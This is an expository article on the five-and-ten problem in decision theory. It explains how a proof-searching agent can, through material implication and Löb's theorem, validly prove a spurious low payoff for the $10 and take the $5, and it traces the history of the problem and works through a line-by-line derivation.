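# The five-and-ten problem: how a proof-based agent can prove its way to the worse choice

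## Background: a program that reasons about its own choice

The five-and-ten problem, from decision theory, concerns a computer program that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Only the money counts, so the program ought to take the $10. But some programs can read their own source code and choose by searching for formal proofs of what follows from each choice. Some natural programs of this kind find a valid proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, so they take the $5. The problem belongs to agent foundations, the study of what it means for a reasoner to act in a world that contains it. Much of the literature comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Following the argument requires a little mathematical logic, nearly all of it developed between 1931 and 1955.

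### Payoff as a function, and payoff as a program

Suppose someone gives the chooser a function f that lists the payoff of each action: f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10. The best action is the one at which f is largest, written arg max f(a), and finding it takes one comparison. The function has a value at both inputs, so even the action not taken has a payoff. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this arrangement with a character called Alexei, who plays a video game. The game receives his button presses and shows him pictures, but he is not part of it, so he never has to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment separate from it.

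Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve, and nobody gives her a function. Which action Emmy takes is one more fact about that environment. With the two bills, Emmy's situation comes down to a pair of programs. One is the agent, and A stands for the number it returns, 5 or 10. The other is the universe, and U stands for the payoff it returns. Demski and Garrabrant give the universe program in essentially this form:

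```
U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The universe program takes no input. Running it runs the agent inside it and produces a single number. Both programs are deterministic, so A is a fixed number even if nobody has computed it yet, just like the hundredth digit of π. If A is 5, then asking what U would be if A were 10 is asking about a logical impossibility, much like asking about π with a different hundredth digit. Yet an agent that compares two actions has to assign a payoff to each, even though it will take only one.

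A proof-based agent tries to fill this gap by searching for formal proofs about what its possible actions imply, then choosing based on what it proves. It has the text of both programs and looks for proofs of sentences such as "if A = 5 then U = 5" and "if A = 10 then U = 10". Both have short proofs. The second, for example, can be proved by assuming that A = 10 and reading the payoff from the first line of the universe program. An agent that finds these two proofs and compares the payoffs will take the $10, but other provable sentences can lead it to take the $5 instead.

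### How a program can contain its own source code

To prove anything about A, the agent needs a description of itself, and it is not obvious that a program can hold one. A program that simply quoted its whole text would have to quote the quotation too, and so on without end. Programmers call the way round this *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores an incomplete text together with an instruction for completing it. Here is an English version:

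> Print this twice, the second time in quotes: "Print this twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who carries out the order writes down the order itself, word for word. A program can rebuild its own text the same way. It can then do anything with that text that it could do with another program's text, such as measure it, run it, or search for proofs about it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that this works in every general-purpose programming language. The agent and the universe program can use the same method to refer to each other.

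### Proof systems, soundness and consistency

A formal proof system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it. The simplest proof-based agent goes through all possible texts in order of length and picks out the ones that are proofs. S stands for the system in which the agent searches. It is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction.

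The language of arithmetic can describe both proofs and programs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that "m codes a proof of the formula with code n" becomes a statement about numbers. We write □P for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of P in S". The language also has a formula to represent every computable function, so "A = 10" and "U = 0" are sentences of S. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) builds on this standard fact about computable functions. If the agent halts and returns 5, then S proves A = 5, since one can turn a step-by-step record of the run into a proof, though possibly a very long one.

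Code numbers also let sentences refer to themselves. The diagonal lemma states that for any property C that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B for which S proves "B if and only if the sentence with B's code number has property C". The construction is similar to the printing trick above. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" as an informal name for both the lemma and Kleene's theorem.

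S is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true, and *consistent* if there is no sentence such that S proves both it and its negation. A sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can be unsound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to it produces a system that is consistent but proves a falsehood. The distinction matters for the two bills because an agent that searched for proofs in an unsound system might take the $5 on the strength of a false theorem, which would not be puzzling. The five-and-ten problem arises even when S is sound and every theorem the agent finds is therefore true.

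### Material implication

How can "if A = 10 then U = 0" be true, when the universe program so plainly pays 10 to an agent that takes the $10? The answer lies in the meaning of "if". The "if P then Q" of ordinary logic, known as material implication, makes no claim about causes or about what would have happened. It is false when P is true and Q is false, and it is true in every other case. For the sentence in question the four cases are these:

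| A = 10 | U = 0 | if A = 10 then U = 0 | With the two bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | impossible under this universe program |
| true | false | **false** | the agent takes the $10 and gets 10 |
| false | true | true | impossible under this universe program |
| false | false | **true** | the agent takes the $5 and gets 5 |

When A = 5, only the last row applies, and the implication is true. Logicians call it *vacuously true*, meaning that it is true only because its "if" part is false. When A = 5, "if A = 10 then U = 10" and "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000" are also true. These implications would contradict one another only if A were 10.

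This convention lets "If n is divisible by 4, then n is even" hold for every whole number n, including 3, where both halves are false, and 6, where only the second half is true. Mathematics would be unworkable if such cases counted as exceptions, but the convention was not meant for weighing up actions.

The same point has a version inside the proof system. From a contradiction, S proves everything. Suppose that S has both P and not-P, and let Q be any sentence at all:

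1. From P, infer "P or Q".
2. From "P or Q" and not-P, infer Q.

Let P be "A = 10" and Q be "U = 0". If S proves that A = 5, it also proves that A is not 10. If we also assume that A = 10, the two lines above give U = 0. So S proves "if A = 10 then U = 0" without using anything about what the universe program does when A = 10. An agent that had a proof of its own action could therefore prove any statement of the form "if I take the other action, then X".

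That alone does not explain why an agent would take the $5. If S is sound, it proves A = 5 only if the agent does return 5, and the agent returns 5 only if its search gives it a reason to. This reasoning seems to assume its own conclusion, but Löb's theorem shows that in certain cases S can still prove that conclusion.

### Löb's theorem and Henkin's question

In words: if S proves "if P is provable, then P", then S proves P. In symbols, with S ⊢ P for "S proves P":

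> If S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

S can also carry out this reasoning about itself, which gives a second, formalised version:

> S ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

S proves "if P is provable, then P" for exactly those P that it proves, even though the sentence is true for every P if S is sound. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose that the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. It still seems safe to assert that if the hypothesis has a proof, then it is true. But if S could prove that assertion, then by Löb's theorem S would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, and would be unsound.

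The theorem came out of a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is *not* provable. If S is consistent, such a sentence has no proof and is therefore true. Henkin instead took a formula, call it H, which expresses that the formula with a certain code number is provable, where that code number is H's own. He asked whether H is "provable or independent" in the system, where independent means that neither H nor its negation has a proof. Informally, H says of itself that it is provable. As Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence*, that phrasing is later than Henkin, who avoided talk of self-reference. The question is hard to settle by intuition, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't, and neither case leads to an obvious contradiction.

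Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He gave one formula that made the sentence provable and another that made it refutable. Henkin objected, in a review that Halbach and Visser quote, that a contrived formula such as "is provable or is equal to q" may apply to exactly the same sentences as "is provable" and still express something different. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) settled the question for every formula that meets a short list of conditions. The ordinary formula for provability in Peano arithmetic meets them, so Henkin's sentence is provable. S proves that H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general theorem, which is the one needed for reasoning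 about agents.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about provability: if S proves P, then S proves □P; S proves that whenever "if P then Q" and P both have proofs, Q has one; and S proves □P → □□P. The short version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* starts from the hypothesis that S proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B that S proves equivalent to □B → P (informally, "if this sentence is provable, then P"). S proves that if B has a proof, then □B → P has one too, because the two are equivalent, and so does □B, by the third fact. Combining those two proofs gives a proof of P, so S proves □B → □P. With the hypothesis □P → P, this yields □B → P, which is equivalent to B, so S proves B. By the first fact S also proves □B, and from □B and □B → P it proves P.

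The same reasoning in everyday language produces a paradox, which Löb included in his paper at the referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence (here A is not the agent's action), and consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If that sentence is true, then A follows. This is just what the sentence states, so the sentence is true, and therefore A is true. Since A was arbitrary, one can "prove" anything this way. The paradox does not arise in S because provability in S is not interchangeable with truth. Inferring P from "P is provable" in S requires a proof in S of that implication, and the theorem's hypothesis supplies one for a single sentence P.

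In most of mathematics, nobody has a proof of □P → P without already having a proof of P, and the theorem works mainly as a limit on what a system can prove about itself. But if a program's source code contains the instruction "on finding a proof of P, do the thing that makes P true", then S can prove □P → P from the code alone. In his expository note on the theorem, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, Patrick LaVictoire writes that the institute is interested in the theorem because it shows the kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

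Barasz and colleagues give an example in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In their version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate. To see why, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes □P → P provable, so P is provable by Löb's theorem, and each copy's search finds a proof. (A program that has to halt can only search for proofs up to some length, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for that case.) Without the theorem, one would guess that both searches fail and both programs defect, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the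 other does. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question without hints, himself included, answered wrongly at first. The argument doesn't depend on P being a good outcome, and the agent that takes the $5 does so by the same use of Löb's theorem, with P a statement about the two bills.

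## Three different arguments called the five-and-ten problem

Forum posts and papers on decision theory use the name "five-and-ten problem" for three different arguments, each of which ends with an agent that wants money taking the $5. In the *optimizer's inference*, the agent reasons that it maximizes money, so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be worth more. In the *heavy ghost* argument, the agent concludes that it will not take the $5, then uses that impossibility to derive a huge payoff for taking it. In the *self-fulfilling low estimate*, the agent proves that the $10 is worth nothing. A design can be vulnerable to one of these arguments but not the others. The low estimate is the hardest to eliminate and the only one that needs Löb's theorem.

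### The optimizer's inference

Much of this work first appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose wiki entry *5-and-10* (last edited in 2026) gives the argument in its shortest form. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it maximizes money, so in that case the $5 must be more money than the $10. It concludes that it should take the $5.

In this argument, which doesn't depend on formal proofs, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the bills, as a bystander might. If a coin dealer passed over a gold coin to pick up a worn copper one, a bystander could reasonably conclude that the copper one was rare. The dealer can't use the same reasoning to decide which coin to pick up.

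Gary Drescher gave a version with numbers in 2009, while proposing a decision theory of his own. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, quoted it and replied. Drescher's agent knows some facts about the universe and itself, has some way of drawing inferences from them, and takes whichever action implies the outcome it ranks highest. Its possible actions are A1, A2 and so on up to An, and each is worth its own number. The agent looks at A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it turns to A6:

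1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I always choose an action of the highest value, and I already know of one worth 7.
3. So A6 is worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6, so the supposition leads to a contradiction. The same steps work for A5 or A1, so every inferior action seems at least as good as A7 once the agent imagines choosing it.

Drescher called the inference sound, and it is, because if a perfect maximizer chose A6, then A6 was at least as good as any other option. The problem is that the agent holds fixed the fact that it maximizes and lets the value of A6 change, whereas comparing the actions requires holding their values fixed. Drescher replied to Yudkowsky that he had meant the example only as a simple illustration of this requirement. He wrote that there are several ways to choose what to hold fixed, and that each gives a different sense of "if". In the discussion under his *Ingredients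 of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky recalls a similar case from Drescher's book, in which someone notices that people usually decide to cross the street only when it is safe, and concludes that deciding to cross will make it safe.

Yudkowsky's remedy cuts the decision off from its causes, using a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl represents causes by a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. To find out what would happen if a variable had another value, one deletes the arrows leading into it, sets the value by hand, and recalculates only the variables downstream. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory does this to the output of the agent's own decision computation. The agent's goals, and the comparison that favoured one action over another, lie upstream. Because the arrows from them are deleted, setting the output to A6 implies nothing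 about whether A6 beat A7, and the payoff calculated downstream is 6.

Yudkowsky illustrates the two kinds of "if" with the Kennedy assassination. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that somebody else did. But if Oswald had not shot him, then on the usual account nobody else would have. An agent considering A6 needs the second kind of "if". The first kind would suit someone who had forgotten the decision and heard from a reliable witness that they chose A6, and who should then conclude that A6 had looked best.

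The remedy works if the agent has the right causal graph, but Yudkowsky conceded that it would be difficult to give an algorithm for finding one, especially when some of the variables are the outputs of computations. In the discussion under his post, Wei Dai offered a treatment without graphs. Dai had recently proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a whole policy for responding to its inputs and doesn't revise its view of the possible worlds as it makes observations. On Dai's account, the agent values A6 by working out what the world program returns, assuming that the agent's program returns A6, without considering why it would have chosen A6. However, Dai left this step to a component that he called "mathematical intuition" and treated as a black box.

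The optimizer's inference is therefore a problem for an agent that assumes it chooses optimally and infers the payoffs from its choice. A proof-based agent doesn't have to do either. Its axioms are those of arithmetic, and its source code describes a search procedure without guaranteeing that the procedure picks the best action.

### The heavy ghost

The other argument in the wiki entry, "sometimes known as the heavy ghost problem", concerns an agent with a definite rule: look at all the sentences of the form "if I do X, then the payoff is y", find the X with the highest y, and do it. Given the two bills, the agent might reason as follows:

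1. The $10 is worth more than the $5, so I will never take the $5.
2. So "I take the $5" is false.
3. A false statement implies anything, so if I take the $5, the payoff is a million dollars, or any other figure.
4. No other action implies a higher payoff, so I take the $5.

The third step uses vacuous truth as ordinary logic allows. The agent takes the $5 because it had ruled out doing so. According to the entry, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself, and an agent that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2010 shows how much this matters.

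In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev (2010) tried to explain how a deterministic program that knows its own code completely could still consider several options. He wrote the agent and the universe as two functions, agent() and world(). The agent searches proofs up to a maximum length and collects every theorem of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where == means "equals". It then picks the theorem with the largest U and returns its A. This is the rule from the heavy ghost argument, with "provable within the limit" in place of "true".

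His example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has filled an opaque box with $1,000,000 if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the player to take a second box as well. The second box always holds $1,000. Slightly tidied, Slepnev's program is:

```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0)
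```

An output of 1 means taking the opaque box alone, and 2 means taking both. The predictor appears only as a call to agent(), since a perfect prediction of a deterministic program equals the program's output. There are short proofs that agent()==2 implies world()==1000 and that agent()==1 implies world()==1000000. Neither proof uses the agent's source code. The agent compares the two figures, returns 1 and gets the million.

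A reader asked why the agent should use proofs when it could run the world program with each possible answer in place of agent(). That would work just as well for this program. But if the predictor ran its own version of the agent, with different code that provably gives the same output, replacing the visible calls to agent() would miss that version, while a proof search could find the connection. Slepnev replied along these lines, but admitted that the advantage was small and said he had wanted to show that an agent with perfect self-knowledge can still consider alternatives. The drawback of using proofs is that the agent accepts any valid implication about its actions, including vacuous ones.

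Suppose the highest utility that Slepnev's agent finds in its search is in the theorem "if A = 5 then U = 1,000,000". Could such a theorem be vacuously true and mislead the agent into taking the $5?

1. The agent returns 5, so S proves A = 5, from a record of the run.
2. Combining this with the theorem, S proves U = 1,000,000.
3. The universe program pays 5 when A = 5, so S also proves U = 5.

S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, the search never finds that theorem, or any other that overstates an action's utility by enough to win the comparison. As Slepnev puts it, the theorem with the highest U has to be correct, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

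This means that the heavy ghost argument must break down somewhere, and for Slepnev's agent it breaks down at the first step. We can see that the agent will never take the $5, but only because we assume that S is consistent. To reach the same conclusion, the agent would have to prove that its search will not find some larger promise for the $5. As participants in the discussion pointed out, that amounts to proving the consistency of its own proof system, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. (Because the search has a length limit, S does have a proof that the agent takes the $10: one can write out the entire run. But that proof is too long for the search to reach. If a proof that A is not 5 lay within the limit with a few lines to spare, the search would also find the million-dollar promise, and S would be inconsistent after all.)

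An agent loses this protection if its designer adds its decision rule to its axioms. One reader of Slepnev's post tried to restate the agent this way. For the two bills, the axioms would be that A is 5 or 10, that U equals A, and that the agent does not take an action if the other one implies a higher payoff. The $10 implies a higher payoff than the $5, so A is not 5, and A = 10. But then "if A = 5 then U = 1,000,000" is vacuously true, so the $5 also implies a higher payoff than the $10. By the last axiom A is not 10 either, so the axioms contradict one another. The reply was that the rules for turning arguments into actions should not be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. An agent that reasons from the axiom "I maximize money" is therefore open to the heavy ghost argument as well as to the optimizer's inference.

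### The self-fulfilling low estimate

Slepnev's defence works when a proof overstates the payoff of the action the agent takes, but not when it understates the payoff of the action the agent rejects. Suppose an agent proves "if A = 5 then U = 5" and "if A = 10 then U = 0", and chooses based on these theorems. It takes the $5 and receives 5, so the first theorem is true. The second is vacuously true because the agent never takes the $10, so nothing contradicts the low estimate. An inflated estimate for the $5 would be contradicted when the agent took the $5 and received only 5.

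So far, this shows only that the bad outcome is consistent. That would be harmless if S never proved the low estimate, but for some agents Löb's theorem guarantees that it will, much as it guarantees FairBot's cooperation with its copy. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent can't correct the resulting error by learning or by thinking about the problem for longer.

Whether a low estimate is harmful depends on how the agent uses its proofs. Slepnev's 2010 agent, as he described it, is safe if the straightforward proof of "if A = 10 then U = 10" is within its length limit. It collects every theorem it can find and chooses the action with the largest figure, so a 0 for the $10 would make no difference once it had found the 10. One reader worked out that if S is consistent, the agent will not even find two figures for the same action. Two figures for a rejected action would contradict each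 other, and from the contradiction the agent could derive a figure large enough to make it choose that action. With a length limit, this also requires room for a few extra lines. The danger arises for agents that don't collect every theorem they can find, for example because they keep the first figure they find for each action.

This distinction is easy to lose. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Benja Fallenstein (2013) calls Slepnev's system vulnerable, but describes it as finding one theorem per action and comparing them. That version is vulnerable to the low estimate in a way the original isn't. Slepnev wrote in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that the proof searchers in some earlier posts were well behaved by construction, but that not all proof searchers are.

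In that post Slepnev credits Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. Fallenstein had commented under the 2010 post that an agent could go wrong by relying on conditionals that were all true. At that stage Fallenstein was worried about agents that use probabilities, and thought Slepnev's proof search was safe unless the proofs became too long. Vladimir Nesov, whose work Slepnev had built on, and a forum user called orthonormal then asked for a formal version. Slepnev supplied one in March 2012, in which an agent receives a valid proof from a separate program and therefore takes an action worth 5 instead of one worth 10. The payoffs match the two bills, but Slepnev wrote of "spurious proofs" and did not use the name "five-and-ten" in the post.

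Fallenstein's note, written for a MIRI workshop in December 2013, uses the name only for the low estimate, with an example in which the agent proves that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 1. The note also links to a comment in the 2009 discussion of timeless decision theory, apparently as the source of the name, which suggests that the label is older than the argument it now usually refers to. The new usage had taken hold by the following year, when Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) gave "the 5-and-10 problem" and "the problem of spurious counterfactuals" as two names for the same behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein discuss the wider subject under the heading of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose "if" part is logically impossible.

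The now-standard version comes from Demski and Garrabrant, who published it in a forum post, *Decision Theory* (October 2018), and in *Embedded Agency* the following year. They cite Fallenstein's note and a 2017 piece by Garrabrant for the problem. The agent's proof that the $10 has a bad result is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent takes the $5, so Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*. For agents that don't work with proofs, they use the broader term "spurious counterfactuals". The wiki entry still describes only the optimizer's inference and the heavy ghost. A designer who read it and used Yudkowsky's and Slepnev's arguments to rule out both could still build an agent that takes the $5.

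## Deriving the spurious proof line by line

### The two programs

The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example starts with a bias towards the better bill. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Slightly reworded, the two programs are:

```
A():
    until time runs out, look for a proof of any sentence like this:
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
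        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                               return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent's list has nine sentences, each giving one figure for each bill, x for the $5 and y for the $10. Fallenstein calls this kind of agent a *meliorizer*. It has a fallback action, here taking the $10, and gives it up only if it finds a proof that another action yields more.

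Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the $5 is worth less than the $10 and a sound system does not prove falsehoods, so one would expect the search to run out of time and the agent to take the $10.

The argument is easiest to follow with an idealised search. Suppose the agent finds a proof of any sentence on its list that has one, and returns 10 if no sentence with x > y has a proof. No real program can search like this, because a program that looks through infinitely many proofs without success never stops. If the search stops at some maximum proof length, the argument needs Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates for sentences that S can verify to be "potentially self-fulfilling".

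### The derivation

Let P be the sentence on the list with x = 5 and y = 0:

> P: (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

S proves each of these lines:

1. **□P → A = 5.** This comes from the agent's code. If P has a proof, the search finds it, and since 5 > 0 the agent returns 5.
2. **A = 5 → U = 5.** This comes from the universe's code, which pays 5 to an agent that takes the $5.
3. **A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0).** This comes from logic alone. A program that returns 5 does not return 10, and an implication with a false "if" part is true.
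4. **A = 5 → P.** Lines 2 and 3 are the two halves of P.
5. **□P → P.** This chains line 1 to line 4.
6. **P.** This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.
7. **A = 5.** Since S proves P, it also proves □P, and line 1 does the rest.

The run of the program agrees with line 7. P has a proof, so the search finds it and the agent returns 5.

For most sentences S could not prove anything like line 5, but here it follows from the text of the two programs.

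P is also true, although its claim that taking the $10 leads to a low payoff is only vacuously true. Demski's entry on the forum LessWrong, *Spurious Counterfactuals* (last edited in 2022), defines such claims as low evaluations of an action that are "only provable because they are self-fulfilling".

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of P exists but doesn't supply one. Applying the theorem's general proof to this P shows what kind of proof the agent finds. It starts from a sentence B that S proves equivalent to □B → P, and shows that a proof of B would yield a proof of P. Given the agent's code, the search would find that proof of P and the agent would take the $5, so P would be true. This establishes □B → P, and the remaining steps are the same as in the general proof. A proof checker would accept the result. Nobody has to plant the proof, because a search through all possible proofs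 eventually reaches it.

### An objection to the first line

Readers who doubt the derivation tend to doubt line 1. The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the same steps, asks what kind of agent could prove that a proof of P would lead it to take the $5, and considers two kinds.

One agent stops at the earliest proof favouring either bill. Even if a proof of P exists, this agent may take the $10 because it found a proof favouring the $10 first. To prove line 1, S would have to rule that out, and the post argues that it can't. The other agent looks only for a proof of P. Line 1 holds for that agent, but the post treats the result as uninteresting because the programmer has "hard-coded" an arbitrary sentence into the agent. According to the post, such an agent either takes the $5 or runs forever.

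Unlike either of these, Demski and Garrabrant's agent always returns 5 when it finds a proof with x > y. A proof that the $10 is better does not stop the search, so it can't interfere with P, and line 1 follows directly from the code. The agent also can't run forever, because it has a time limit and a fallback. The objection does apply to an agent with competing stopping conditions, for which the order of the search matters.

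The complaint about hard-coding is harder to dismiss. Of the nine sentences, P is the only one with x > y that could be true in this universe, even though the code doesn't single it out and x > y looks like a reasonable test of whether the $5 is better.

### What the nine sentences amount to

The universe program pays 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10. So if x = 5, the first half of the sentence is true whatever the agent does. For any other x, it is true only vacuously, when the agent doesn't take the $5. Likewise, the second half is always true if y = 10, and otherwise it is true only when the agent doesn't take the $10. S can prove this from the universe's code and the fact that the agent returns either 5 or 10.

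| x, for the $5 | y, for the $10 | The sentence is true | What the agent does on finding a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | always | keeps searching |
| 5 | 5 | exactly when A = 5 | keeps searching |
| 5 | 0 | exactly when A = 5 | **returns 5** |
| 0 | 10 | exactly when A = 10 | keeps searching |
| 10 | 10 | exactly when A = 10 | keeps searching |
| 0 | 0 | never | keeps searching |
| 0 | 5 | never | keeps searching |
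| 10 | 0 | never | **returns 5** |
| 10 | 5 | never | **returns 5** |

Three pairs make the agent return 5. The sentences for (10, 0) and (10, 5) are wrong about both bills, so they could be true only if the agent took neither. They are contradictions, so S proves them only if S is inconsistent. The sentence for (5, 0) is P, which S proves is equivalent to A = 5. The derivation above used only half of this, that A = 5 implies P. For the other half, suppose that P is true and A = 10. Then U would be 0 by P and 10 by the universe's code, which is impossible, so A = 5.

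We can now replace P by the shorter sentence A = 5. The agent returns 5 if S proves A = 5. It also returns 5 if S proves one of the contradictions, but an inconsistent S proves everything, including A = 5, so this adds no new case. S can follow this reasoning too, and it therefore proves:

> A = 5 if and only if □(A = 5).

In this universe, the agent takes the $5 exactly when S proves that it will, even though it seemed to compare payoffs. The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reaches the same conclusion and illustrates it with a deliberately absurd rule. Someone can drink coffee, worth 1, or die, worth −100. They die if there is a proof that they will, and otherwise drink the coffee. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. This version makes it obvious that proving one will do something is no reason to do it, while the comparison x > y makes the same rule harder to see in the program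 for the two bills.

### Henkin's sentence again

In 1952, Henkin asked whether a sentence that S proves equivalent to its own provability is provable in S, a question whose history Halbach and Visser trace. For this agent, "A = 5" is such a sentence, so which bill the agent takes depends on whether "A = 5" is provable.

This also explains why intuition helps so little. As with Henkin's sentence, either answer seems consistent. Suppose the search fails and the agent takes the $10, as one would expect. Checking this outcome against the code reveals no contradiction, because "A = 5 if and only if □(A = 5)" holds when both sides are false. Ruling it out requires Löb's theorem.

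The fixed point theorem of provability logic explains more generally why the code leaves only one possibility. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved it independently in 1975. Provability logic treats □ as a logical operator and takes Löb's theorem as an axiom. According to the theorem, if S proves a sentence p equivalent to a formula in which p occurs only inside □, then p is equivalent to a formula that doesn't contain p, and any two sentences satisfying the same condition are equivalent to each other. In this sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, "self-reference is not really necessary". Most proofs of the theorem include a method for computing the formula without p.

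That gives a designer a mechanical check, at least for agents with an idealised search. The designer writes p for "A = 5" and translates the agent's code into a condition on p. For Demski and Garrabrant's agent, the condition is that p is equivalent to □p. The sentence 0 = 0 satisfies this condition, since it is true and S proves that it is provable. By uniqueness, A = 5 is equivalent to 0 = 0, so the agent takes the $5.

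An agent that disregards proofs about its own action can still be caught in the loop, because the loop can pass through a second program. Garrabrant considers such an agent in the discussion under his and abramdemski's forum version of the example. He assumes that it takes the $5 if it finds conflicting accounts of its payoffs. He then gives it a twin with the same source code and the same choice, and adds a checker that pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the twin does whatever it does, so taking the $10 yields 10. If it can also prove that the twin takes the $5, then taking the $10 leads to a mismatch and yields 0. These accounts conflict, so the agent and its twin both take the $5. A proof that both take the $5 would therefore make both take it, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

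### Two figures for the same bill

S also proves the ordinary valuation of the $10. "A = 10 → U = 10" follows from the first line of the universe program, and "A = 10 → U = 0" is the second half of P. A reader who sees both theorems side by side may suspect that something has gone wrong with S. Combining them gives only this:

1. If A = 10, then U = 10.
2. If A = 10, then U = 0.
3. U is a single number, so A is not 10.

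The conclusion is true because the agent takes the $5. S would be inconsistent if it also proved A = 10, but A = 10 is false, so a sound system doesn't prove it.

Of the nine sentences in the table, S therefore proves the three with x = 5. One of them is (5, 10), which gives the correct value of both bills. Its proof is short, so the agent will probably find it early in the search. The agent doesn't act on it, because 5 is not greater than 10, and keeps searching until it finds P. It may well have had the correct values for most of the run before it takes the $5.

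Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this position because it acts on the highest figure it can prove. Demski and Garrabrant's agent lacks this protection because it responds only to a low figure for the $10, not to a high one.

### The payoffs that the derivation uses

None of the seven lines uses the payoff for taking the $10. The proof uses the universe's code only in line 2, to get the payoff for taking the $5. If we change the payoff for the $10 to a million dollars, every line still holds and the agent still takes the $5. If we change it to 0, the agent also takes the $5, but now correctly, because P follows from the universe's code alone.

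A commenter under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* took this gap for a mistake in the argument. The commenter could not see where the proof used the fact that the alternative to $5 is $10, rather than something we may assume is worth nothing. The proof doesn't use this fact, though the agent can prove "A = 10 → U = 10". A valid proof doesn't have to use every available fact, and adding true premises can't make it invalid, so giving the agent more information about the $10 leaves the proof of P intact.

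Slepnev's earlier construction, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, has the same feature. Its spurious sentence is that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. Slepnev remarks that the spurious proof "can just ignore" the branch of the universe program that yields 10.

The figures on the agent's list do matter. The derivation needs a figure for the $10 that is lower than the true payoff of the $5, and the only one available is 0, which neither bill pays. Suppose that the list contained only 5 and 10. The one pair with x > y would then be (10, 5), whose sentence is a contradiction. The agent would take the $5 only if S were inconsistent, so with a consistent S it would take the $10. (With the idealised search, S could not prove that the agent takes the $10, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.)

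This is not much use as a safeguard, because a designer would have to know the payoffs beforehand to draw up such a list. Suppose an empty envelope replaces the $5. With the original list of 0, 5 and 10, the agent leaves the envelope alone, because no figure on the list is below 0. But if the designer adds −1 to allow for losses, the relevant sentence becomes "if I take the envelope I get 0, and if I take the $10 I lose a dollar". A proof of this sentence would make the agent take the envelope, and taking the envelope would make the sentence true. The agent therefore takes the empty envelope and leaves the $10.

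### The mirror-image agent

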